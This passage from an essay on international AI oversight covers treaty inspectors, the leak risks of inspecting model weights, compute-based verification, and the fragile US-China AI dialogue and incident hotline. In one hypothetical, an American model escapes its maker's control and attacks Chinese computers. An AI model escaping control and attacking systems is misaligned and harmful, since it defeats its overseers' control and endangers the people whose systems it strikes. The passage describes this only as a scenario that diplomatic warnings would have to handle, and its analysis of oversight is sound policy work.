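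Under the treaty draft, inspectors representing the United States and China would have to approve the larger permitted runs in person. Each government would believe its own inspectors, but they could also tell it what they remembered. Since the CIA is reportedly briefing American companies on Chinese AI, China would have good reason to worry that what an American inspector learned might reach those companies. International staff would reduce this problem but not remove it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, so the body would have to recruit many of its experts from companies it inspects, and some would go back.

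An archive would let the body re-examine evidence after a dispute, but it would also be a target for capable intelligence services. Leaving sealed files with the company would avoid most of that risk, but the body could rely on them only if the company could not refuse to open them.

A body that refused intelligence would be easier to defend against charges of bias, but it could check only the data centres that countries had declared. Alternatively, it could accept intelligence as a lead but not as proof. In the engineer's case, the body would need little more than an address and a date, which reveal much less about the source than the full report would.

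A rival could abuse such a rule by naming a competitor's best laboratory, so the body should look for a second sign before sending anyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) lists several triggers for closer scrutiny, including missing reports, credible tips from third parties, and chip use that doesn't match the declared work. Requiring two of them would prevent some abuse, though a well-hidden site might never produce a second trigger.

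### Whether AI secrets are too valuable to inspect

The comparison with nuclear inspectors may be too optimistic. An inspector who visits an enrichment plant learns something about it, but someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. The weights of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive.

In the earlier model of when a provider will share, raising the possible loss from 100 to 1,000 cuts the acceptable leak risk from 20% to 2%. At 2%, only four people could read the secret for a year, and the chance of a break-in would have to be negligible. A body whose members include the world's best hackers could not credibly promise so low a risk. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

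But the body can often confirm that a company is complying without holding its weights. In the engineer's case, it only needs to know how much computing the company used. The forbidden run would have taken 2.8 million chip-hours, or 39% of the monthly capacity of a data centre with 10,000 chips. Suppose the company disguised the run as ordinary jobs of equal size. If inspectors picked ten jobs at random and repeated them on secure computers at the site, they would have a 99% chance of catching at least one false declaration, and only the result would need to leave the building.

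This is a good answer for limits on computing, at least at known data centres, but such limits may not be enough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after three years a company could achieve with 10^24 operations what takes 27 × 10^24 now. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better methods and limits larger training runs to approved techniques. Inspectors have to read code and interview researchers to check this, and they can't forget what they learn. Research also needs relatively few chips, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, so chip counts would reveal little of it.

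A halt would make some of these secrets less valuable, because a rival that learned a better training method could not legally use it for a large training run. Secrecy is therefore a bigger problem for designs like Belfield's, where companies would keep competing. But existing models would still be worth stealing during a halt, and a government that expected the treaty to collapse would still want better training methods.

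### What the United States and China have agreed to

No design would work without the United States and China, which disagree about whether the world needs such a body. According to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), the United States sees no need for global controls, while China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites Robinson's 2025 proposal for a UN-convened agency by 2028, but an agency by that date now looks very unlikely.

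Direct talks between the United States and China have also been fragile. When they met in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, which Brookings calls a mismatch. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the talks did not continue after the American administration changed.

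In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to hold a new dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. By mid-November, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or which incidents they would report, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

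The channel has no third party, so each government would tell its secrets directly to its main rival. If an American model escaped and attacked Chinese computers, a quick warning might stop China from treating the attack as deliberate, but it would also reveal what the model could do and that its maker had lost control of it. The warning could be brief, though. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal by Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University for a military hotline, on which a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

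Emergency calls also help only if someone answers them. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, points out that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023 and may wait days for their leaders to decide on a response. An automated cyber attack could be over by then.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that China and the United States can cooperate on practical matters while they compete. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. A shared definition of an AI incident would be a good first choice, because without one each government has to guess when the other expects a warning. It is also among the items that Thurnherr would share by default.
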